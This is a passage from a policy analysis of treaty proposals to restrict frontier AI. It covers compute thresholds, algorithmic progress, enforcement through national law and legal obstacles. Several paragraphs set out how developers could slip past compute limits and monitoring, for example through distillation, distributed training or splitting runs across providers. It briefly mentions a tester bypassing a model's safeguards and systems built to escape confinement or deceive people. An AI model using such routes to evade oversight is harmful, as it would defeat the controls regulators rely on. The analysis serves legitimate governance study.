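| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | No lower tier | 10²⁷, unless the project approves and the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research | None |
| Aguirre (Keep the Future Human) | 10²⁵ in total, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second when running | 10²⁷ in total, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running | None above 10²⁷ |

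The figure of 50 to 100 is Scher and colleagues' count for mid-2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps the most thorough public records. Its *Data on AI Models* listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP as of June 2025, plus another 22 that it could not rule out. It also reports that about two models a month appeared above that threshold during 2024. At that pace the total would have roughly doubled by now. At the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models, so several hundred would fall within MIRI's supervised range or above it.

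No known model exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP, but an unreported one may well do so. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate one would have passed 10²⁷ some five months after Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips and would have occupied around half of OpenAI's supply for three months. Chip supply has since become less of an obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in 2025, so a run on 200,000 of them would occupy about 12 per cent.

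All these counts are rough because many developers do not publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI considers its confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds a limit, so a treaty would have to require developers to keep and disclose records of the compute they use.

### Why the authors chose these numbers

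Hausenloy and colleagues picked 10²⁴ in 2023 because it was close to what frontier models then used. Miotti describes it as around the size of ChatGPT and argues that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Miotti opposes a higher limit on the grounds that GPT-4 already did better than most people in several professional and university entrance exams, and that some laboratory leaders expected human-level AI within a few years. *Taking control* also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Moravec was predicting processing speed and gave no figure for the total computation used in training. Miotti also warns that AGI could appear outside MAGIC if the threshold were "too low", which must be a slip, because a lower threshold restricts more development outside MAGIC.

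Scher and colleagues proposed the same limit two years later, for different reasons. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they wanted a safety margin because setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They judged 10²⁴ safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. That is a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for its V3 model. Monitoring would begin at 10²², because models of that size had so far been harmless and a hobbyist would not reach it by accident. Reaching it would take sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000, a week at full speed. They call all their figures guesses that need more study.

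Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because it was more than any developer had used at the time. Keep the Future Human presents the limit as a backstop against superintelligence. It concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent an AGI capable of serious harm unless the limit is quite low, and it proposes liability and licensing to deal with that risk. MacAskill does not explain why he chose 10²⁷, but he too relies on a second rule, the bar on automating AI research. The thousandfold gap between the two groups is therefore partly due to how much each relies on the compute limit, which defines the monopoly in the proposals by Miotti and by Hausenloy and colleagues, but in MacAskill's determines which companies must ask permission.

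A limit could also apply to the exclusive developer. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and the laboratory itself could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would partly answer the objection that nobody, including an international body, can safely go past the limit. It would also leave the laboratory little to do that others had not already done, since twelve of the models on Epoch AI's list were trained with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

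### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Gains in training efficiency weaken any fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a fixed limit allows as much capability as this amount would have bought at the start:

original limit × 2^(t/h)

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months (8 × log₂10). A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow developers to train a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations when the treaty began.

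Other estimates seemed at first to confirm this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, with halving times of eight, seven and a half, and six months. The wider evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much less consistent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) covers the same years as Ho's study and finds slower progress, about 2.1-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold a year from the falling cost of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, finds that most estimates at a fixed level of performance lie between 2.5 and 3.5, but settles on 6.3 overall.

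MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is the outlier. It combines Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on a general index of model intelligence. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model has needed so far to reach that level. That requirement falls sixtyfold a year by a weighted average and about sixteenfold by the median. In the online discussion of the paper, contributors pointed out that a few inefficient early models can inflate the average and that many commercial models are missing. One preferred the median for that reason.

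| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Halving time | Time until 10²⁴ buys what 10²⁵ did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 11 months | 37 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Eli | 6.3× | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

A sixfold yearly gain in compute efficiency is probably the best single estimate for a treaty to use. It is the top of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range and close to Eli's estimate. The threefold estimates mostly describe improvements in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but a treaty limit would also have to remain effective despite better data and better methods of training the model afterwards. At sixfold a year, the time until training with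 10²⁴ operations gives the results that once required 10²⁵ falls from 27 months to about 15.

A ban might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Outsiders confined to 10²⁴ FLOP would have trouble making such discoveries. The exclusive developer could still make them, which would make leaks from its laboratory more dangerous.

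If progress continues anyway, the limit eventually becomes useless. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably fail if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A very good card might perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or nearly 10²¹ in 100 days. If a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much, were dangerous, a single card could train an equally capable model after 6.3 years of threefold annual progress, 3.9 years of sixfold progress, or 1.7 years of sixtyfold progress.

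### What training compute misses

The formula at the start of this section describes pre-training. Developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways, so a treaty that counted only pre-training would not cover them.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, used to require little compute compared with pre-training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had done reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training, so a limit on pre-training alone would have missed about half of that model's training compute. The effect was smaller for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, made by training V3 further. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, though both figures are too rounded to give the difference precisely.

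Whether this matters depends on the treaty's wording. Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include later training. Scher and colleagues count every process that adjusts a model's parameters, but do not specify whether to add up the compute from successive training runs on the same model. If each run is counted separately, a developer could avoid monitoring by improving a model through a long series of runs, each just under 10²² FLOP.

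A model can also do better by using more computation when it answers. It can reason at length before replying, or try a problem 100 times and keep the best attempt, without adding to its training compute. These methods are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given score on difficult tests has been falling five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI puts the yearly fall at ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. A user with a fixed budget can therefore buy many more attempts each year from legal models.

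Aguirre's limit on running speed is the only one in the table that covers this, and it is loose. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations to produce a token, so the limit would allow:

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 50 million tokens per second

That is about as much text as 15 million people produce talking at once. The limit might stop a superintelligence that ran on 100,000 chips, but it would not affect a company whose model ran for an hour on each hard question.

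Distillation is a bigger problem for a monopoly. It means training a small model on the answers of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained a model with 32 billion parameters on them. On a set of hard mathematics competition problems, the small model got 73 per cent right, compared with R1's 80 per cent. When DeepSeek tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of the same size instead, it reached only 47 per cent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the distillation took:

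6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than a sixth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. If an exclusive developer sold access to its best model, customers could use the model's answers to make copies of it while staying well below all the proposed limits. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict what customers could ask, watch for people collecting answers in bulk, or keep its best models to itself.

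Distributed training uses the same amount of compute but makes it harder to find. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. In 2025 the company used computers around the world for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning suits distributed training because much of the work is generating answers, which separate machines can do with little communication.

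Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. Five such groups working together could reach 10²⁴ in a year with about $2.5 million of chips, plus a few extra chips to make up for slow connections. The MIRI agreement would treat machines that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal. But inspectors would have to discover that five small, individually lawful sets of chips were training the same model.

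### Limits on abilities, methods and chips

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it. Such a limit would not need constant adjustment as compute gets cheaper. But they rejected the idea because a model's abilities are so hard to predict that a developer might learn it had broken the law only after building the forbidden model.

Auditors could test a model at intervals during training, as MacAskill suggests, and stop the run when an ability began to appear. The tests would have to be convincing enough to justify halting an expensive project. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who proposed a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A clear positive result would be hard to dismiss, but the trial would be slow and would cover only one danger.

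MacAskill's own test, whether a model can "meaningfully automate" AI research, also depends heavily on judgment. A model might write most of a laboratory's code without choosing any of its experiments, and in Forethought's draft treaty, the exclusive developer would decide whether that counted. The test applies only to training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then two years after the treaty began, companies could stay within that limit and train models that would have required 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start, without taking the test.

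A treaty could instead reserve certain methods. The MIRI agreement's list of approved methods, which applies above 10²² FLOP, covers model designs, ways of preparing data, and training algorithms, but not prompting, because a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Only a limit on methods could restrict a discovery before it made powerful AI cheap to build. It would also restrict a lot of ordinary work, since a faster training algorithm may be as useful for reading X-rays as for building a general model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their definition of AI may be too broad.

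Keep the Future Human has a much shorter list of forbidden work, including building systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, or are meant to escape confinement or deceive people. Few people would defend a right to build such systems. But a ban on deliberate attempts would not apply to a company that got the same abilities from general training without aiming for them.

The broadest approach is to limit how many chips anyone may hold. This would restrict pre-training, reinforcement learning, distillation and long reasoning, since all of them need chips. But companies also need chips to serve their customers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 25 minutes, if a single training run could use them all. A limit low enough to prevent forbidden training would shut down ChatGPT.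 A regulator would therefore still have to check what large holders were doing with their chips, and the limit would mainly define who was too small to need checking.

No single measure covers everything, so the most defensible approach would combine a limit on training compute with restrictions on unmonitored chips. The limit would count all training compute, including reinforcement learning and the compute used to produce distillation data. Capability tests could require a developer to stop before reaching the limit, but passing them should not exempt the developer from it.

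### Who could move the limit

If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two to keep the capability it allows constant. The power to change the limit therefore matters as much as its initial value.

Miotti would let MAGIC change the limit. MacAskill would also let the consortium change its limit, and since the draft treaty does not make this a major decision, the United States could raise or lower it alone. In Aguirre's plan, the jurisdictions that host AI systems would adjust the limits, so they would need some way to stop one country from setting a higher limit to attract companies.

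Under the MIRI agreement, the director of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto approval, which would restore the old limit, by then looser. A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically on a fixed schedule unless the council voted to keep it unchanged, so that a veto would let the stricter limit take effect.

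Reviews would also have to be frequent. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the 2023 draft treaty that accompanied *Taking control* provides for a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months. If meetings were annual, threefold progress a year would leave the limit three times too loose by the next meeting, and sixteenfold progress would leave it sixteen times too loose, which is more than the largest training runs grow in a year.

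Regulators would also face pressure to raise compute thresholds as more models exceed them. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator would have to oversee many more models or raise its threshold. A complete ban avoids this problem because it leaves no models to review. But officials would have to examine every project between the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, and lowering the thresholds as algorithms improve, which is the safest response, would give them more projects each year.

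### Models already above the limit

When a limit of 10²⁴ came into force, many models above it would already exist. Scher and colleagues point to an arms-control precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to get below the new limits. A navy can prove that it has broken up a battleship, but a company that has published a model's weights can delete only its own copy, and thousands of other people may have copies too.

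Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed the best commercial ones by an average of only four months on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. If governments set a limit that matched the best commercial models and then took a year to ratify the treaty, anyone could probably download a model that exceeded it before the treaty came into force.

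Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that bans on open models above a compute threshold are impossible to implement in practice, partly because training a strong model costs little compared with running one for large numbers of users. If one country banned such models, another could fund them. A worldwide limit would restrict new releases better than a national one, but it would not recall models already released.

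Scher and colleagues, who would leave existing models in use, would restrict further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is enough for:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 240 billion tokens

This is about 30 times as much text as the DeepSeek distillation used under the same assumptions. The rule would prevent someone from doubling a large model's training, but it would still allow more than enough training to teach the model new skills. Inspectors would have to approve training above 10²² FLOP, but an owner could stay below that level and train the same model on up to 24 billion tokens without telling anyone.

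The limits of 10²⁷ avoid most of these difficulties by permitting everything that companies are likely to have released. But they also permit models far stronger than the ones that worried Hausenloy and colleagues in 2023. With a limit of 10²⁴, an exclusive developer's monopoly would cover only new training. Until its own models overtook the ones already in circulation, it could offer its members little that they could not download.

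## How national laws and regulators would enforce the ban

A limit on training compute would bind companies only once a government wrote it into national law. A treaty creates duties for the states that join it, and in most countries prosecutors need a domestic statute before they can charge anyone. Each member would therefore have to ban work reserved for the consortium on its own territory, and catch and punish anyone who broke the ban.

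Under such a statute, cloud providers and data centres would report to a national regulator, inspectors would check the reports, and courts would punish the violations that inspectors found. Inspectors would need the reports to know which sites to visit. If parliament set no penalties, the regulator could object to violations but not have them punished.

### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already works this way. Article VII requires each member to pass implementing legislation and make what the Convention prohibits a crime under its own law. According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority CWC, each member must also report these measures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international inspectorate, and set up a national authority to deal with it. Article VI covers industry.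 *National Implementation Measures*, a guide by the London non-profit VERTIC, says members must ensure that anyone under their jurisdiction makes and uses toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes, so governments are responsible for private companies' compliance too.

The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* describes how British organisations enter their declarations in a secure database and the national authority passes them to the OPCW. In August and September 2025, Britain also declared what its facilities expected to do in 2026. Under an AI treaty, companies could similarly declare the large training runs they planned for the next year, and inspectors could compare those plans with the chips and electricity each company bought.

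Many members have still not done what Article VII requires. By July 2025, 130 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures, 36 had partial laws, and 27 had passed none or had not reported any, according to the OPCW (2025). A year earlier, 128 had complete laws, according to a statement published by the OPCW (2025). At that rate, the remaining 63 members would take more than 30 years to complete theirs.

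Gaps like these would matter more for AI. A chemical plant is hard to move, but a company can ship chips abroad or rent them over the internet. If it trained a forbidden model in a country without a statute, that country would be breaching the treaty, but local prosecutors might have nothing to charge the company with.

A national law can implement every part of a treaty and still weaken it by adding an exception. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the Convention does not allow. The same clause in an American AI law could keep inspectors out of some of the world's most important data centres.

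The Convention also has no exclusive developer. Each member may make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection at approved facilities, and may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Supporters of an AI treaty would have to persuade states to reserve the equivalent exception for the consortium instead of keeping it for themselves.

### Licences, reports and chip registers

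In *Taking control*, Miotti leaves projects between the danger and moratorium thresholds to national regulators certified by MAGIC. As illustrations, he suggests that a developer might have to show that its system could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, have a numerical goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of dying of cancer. Without a comparable figure for AI, two certified regulators could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

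Certification would still give MAGIC more influence than the OPCW has. The OPCW can report that a country has no implementing law, but it cannot stop that country's chemical companies from operating. If a country lost its certified regulator, its AI companies would lose the right to work above the danger threshold, so they would have a reason to lobby for a competent regulator.

The regulator would also need to know who was training what. Miotti would have developers register large projects in a government database. A cloud provider under orders to block large runs could recognise one without reading the customer's data, because it knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. For 1,000 chips over 30 days:

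1,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Several proposals limit the computing power used to train a model, and a cloud provider could block a job that reached the limit before it finished. But if the customer split the work equally among ten providers, each would see only a tenth of it. The regulator would have to combine their reports, and the providers would have to check customers' identities, as banks do, to catch people using several company names. A company with its own data centres, such as Google, would be reporting on itself.

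The MIRI agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, relies more on tracking chips. It would give each state 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and make sure it was at a declared site. A register would list each cluster's location, chips and connections, with serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap.

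Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors could distinguish this from training partly by checking the connections between chips, because training currently needs far more data to pass between them. Slower cables would hinder training but still allow companies to run models. Monitoring would be continuous. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are present.

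National regulators would have less discretion under this plan than under Miotti's. Before a supervised training run could begin anywhere in the world, an American and a Chinese inspector would each have to approve it in writing. The national agency would mainly enforce the law. It would stay in touch with researchers, punish forbidden work and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues also suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

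Both plans use export controls against states that stay outside. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, chip sales between members would normally be approved, and sales to anyone else would be refused. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the Executive Council's consent even between members, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, which would give them some access to AI without the means to train a forbidden model.

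### When the regulator and the international body disagree

If a national regulator licensed a training run that MAGIC considered dangerous, MAGIC could withdraw the regulator's certification. The company would still have a valid licence under national law unless the statute provided otherwise. Withdrawal would also harm every other AI company in the country, so MAGIC might hesitate. Miotti's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, only requires states in a dispute to consult and settle it by peaceful means of their choice. A three-month training run could finish before they agreed on a method.

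Under the MIRI agreement, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Executive Council could then call for sanctions or require the state to give up chips. It could also order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But each of these decisions would need consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres.

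The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses this rule. When one member requests a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has requested one in more than 25 years, so nobody knows whether a major power would comply. The rule would still suit an AI treaty better, because a suspected member could not veto its own inspection.

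Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a member with credible evidence of a serious violation could sabotage or even bomb a data centre as a last resort. The Council would review the attack only afterwards. A disagreement about a licence could thus become a military crisis if the ordinary procedure failed.

A disagreement is easier to handle when the national regulator refuses a project that the international body would allow, because the company would lose money but nobody would be in greater danger. Miotti's draft expressly lets states adopt stricter rules. The safest arrangement would require both the national regulator and the international body to approve a project, and let either stop it. For that to work, national law would have to suspend a licence automatically when the international body objected.

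Courts might not accept an automatic suspension without a hearing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down an EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no fair chance to contest it. The court did so even though the UN Security Council had required the freeze. An AI company could make the same argument as Kadi. A statute could suspend the company's training run immediately and guarantee a hearing within days, since it is usually easier to undo the harm from wrongly pausing a run than from wrongly approving it.

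### How far present law goes

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving regulators the powers they would need to enforce a ban. Developers must notify the European Commission about models above the Act's compute threshold, and must assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly regulates what companies put on the European market. It exempts military systems and much research before release, both of which a ban would have to cover.

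American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws would give a national regulator useful information, but they do not require a company to get permission before training a model.

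The penalties are also much too small to enforce a ban. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and a developer might willingly pay it for a lead in AI. By comparison, making a chemical weapon in Britain can lead to life imprisonment.

None of the four laws reserves any AI development for a public body. A government that joined an exclusive regime could reuse the laws' definitions and reporting systems, but it would have to add the ban, a power to stop training, and an exemption for the international developer.

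### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can stop people from using a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to cut off access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July.

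The department probably relied on export controls, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, without public consultation, and had already done so to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had used these controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

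The legal basis for enforcing the ban through export controls is doubtful. Rozenshtein points out that using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export, and that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to change this. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export rules are also a poor fit. The Biden administration created an export control category for model weights, but the Trump administration abolished it in May 2025.

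The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The government said a trusted tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. A national regulator would face similar disputes, often with more at stake and as little time to decide.

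The episode is good evidence that a state can quickly withdraw a model that a law-abiding company runs on servers the company controls. It is weaker evidence about a ban on development, because the order did not require Anthropic to stop training or delete the models' weights. The order also would not have worked on a model that anyone could download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models can work only at the right chokepoints.

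The order also influenced other companies. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as licensing in practice, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licence. The think tank warns that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics, and calls for public disclosure and judicial review. A treaty would carry the same risk, because a national regulator could enforce the ban more strictly against companies the government disliked than against those it favoured.

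The administration finalised its framework for frontier models in August but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would conflict with an international ban, since foreign inspectors might need to examine American models.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

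In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

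The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which would include much of what other authors call AGI. The summary contains no compute cap, and the agency would have to decide whether a model met this definition, probably by testing it. It would then supervise the destruction of any model that did. The summary makes no exception for an international laboratory, so an exclusive developer could not build superintelligence in the United States unless Congress amended the law.

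The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Britain has its own bill, according to Perrigo. The Center for American Progress describes two other American bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the government's power to restrict models.

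### Passing the law

Miotti suggests that an American or British ban could begin with an executive order. That would be legally risky in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. An order closing a large part of the AI industry would face a similar challenge unless an existing statute clearly allowed it.

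A treaty would need the support of two thirds of the US Senate. Congress would then have to pass a statute to create criminal offenses and fund a regulator. Alternatively, Congress could approve the whole agreement by ordinary legislation, which requires fewer votes in the Senate but also needs the approval of the House.

The statute would have to state clearly that it covered small groups using rented chips as well as large companies. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned a Pennsylvania woman's conviction under the chemical weapons law for putting toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and letterbox. The judges held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

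Each EU member state is responsible for its own national security, so the EU could not ban military AI by itself. All 27 members would probably have to ratify the treaty. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which suggests that one parliament could easily delay the treaty.

### Property

The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention this as a way to gather chips, though their agreement would leave chips in private hands. Buying them would be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, computing power equal to OpenAI's 1.7 million would cost:

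1,700,000 × ($500,000 ÷ 16) ≈ $53 billion

Restricting what owners do with their chips would be much cheaper. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could ban the sale of eagle feathers, even legally acquired ones, without compensating their owners. An AI company that could still run its existing models would have a weaker claim to compensation than the feather traders, who could not sell their stock at all. A company forced to hand its models over to the exclusive developer would have a much stronger claim.

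European law makes a similar distinction between taking property and controlling its use, but governments sometimes pay compensation in either case. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over its decision to close their nuclear plants early. Foreign owners of data centres might also bring claims under investment treaties.

### Code and research

US appeals courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer source code as speech. Model weights are a harder case because an automated process produces them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to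 regulate models with published weights.

The research ban in the MIRI agreement would be much harder to defend in court than a limit on large training runs, because it covers publishing and teaching rather than what people do with machines. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether such secrecy is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked, but dropped the case before it reached the Court.

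The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects scientific research but allows limits that are necessary and proportionate. A government would find it easier to justify banning a few dangerous methods than banning all research that might make AI more efficient.

### Competition and trade

Congress could exempt an exclusive developer from American competition law. Without an exemption, AI companies that agreed among themselves to stop competing might be breaking that law, even if their motive was safety.

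The EU would have more difficulty, because its founding treaties limit what legislation can do. Governments may grant exclusive rights, but the holder must normally obey competition rules. In 1991 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany's public employment agency could not keep a monopoly on recruiting executives if it was plainly unable to meet demand. An exclusive developer that withheld its best models would also fail to meet demand, though deliberately. Its lawyers could argue that the monopoly's purpose was safety and that ordinary competition would defeat that purpose.

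Export controls could also conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization, which forbid most limits on exports and most discrimination between members. Governments would invoke the exception for essential security interests, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that WTO panels may review whether a state has used this exception properly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent, because it restricts trade with countries that have not joined it and no state has challenged it at the WTO. A UN Security Council resolution would give AI controls a firmer legal basis, since WTO rules allow measures that states take under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

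## Legal personality, immunities and the powers of the host state

A national law that banned private work on frontier AI would also have to allow the consortium to operate. The consortium would need to own chips, hire staff and sign contracts in countries whose governments could interfere with its work. Legal personality would let it hold rights and duties in its own name, and immunity would protect it from national courts and officials. Both depend on the terms of the treaties that states agree to, and on whether the host state complies with them.

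### How an organisation becomes a legal person

In September 1948, members of a Zionist militant group shot dead Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible government, as a state can when someone harms its citizens. The UN Charter did not settle the question.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN has legal personality. The court reasoned that member states must have given it this status because they had assigned it important tasks, which it could not carry out if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. By the same logic, an organisation has any power essential to its duties, even if its founding treaty does not mention it. The judges agreed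 unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and decided by 11 votes to 4 that it could also claim for the victim's losses.

The International Court of Justice has said that the UN is not a super-state, but the doctrine of implied powers could still be dangerous in an AI treaty. A developer whose purpose was to protect humanity from reckless rivals could argue that it needed powers its members had never discussed, such as entering private data centres. The founders could limit this risk by listing what the developer may not do.

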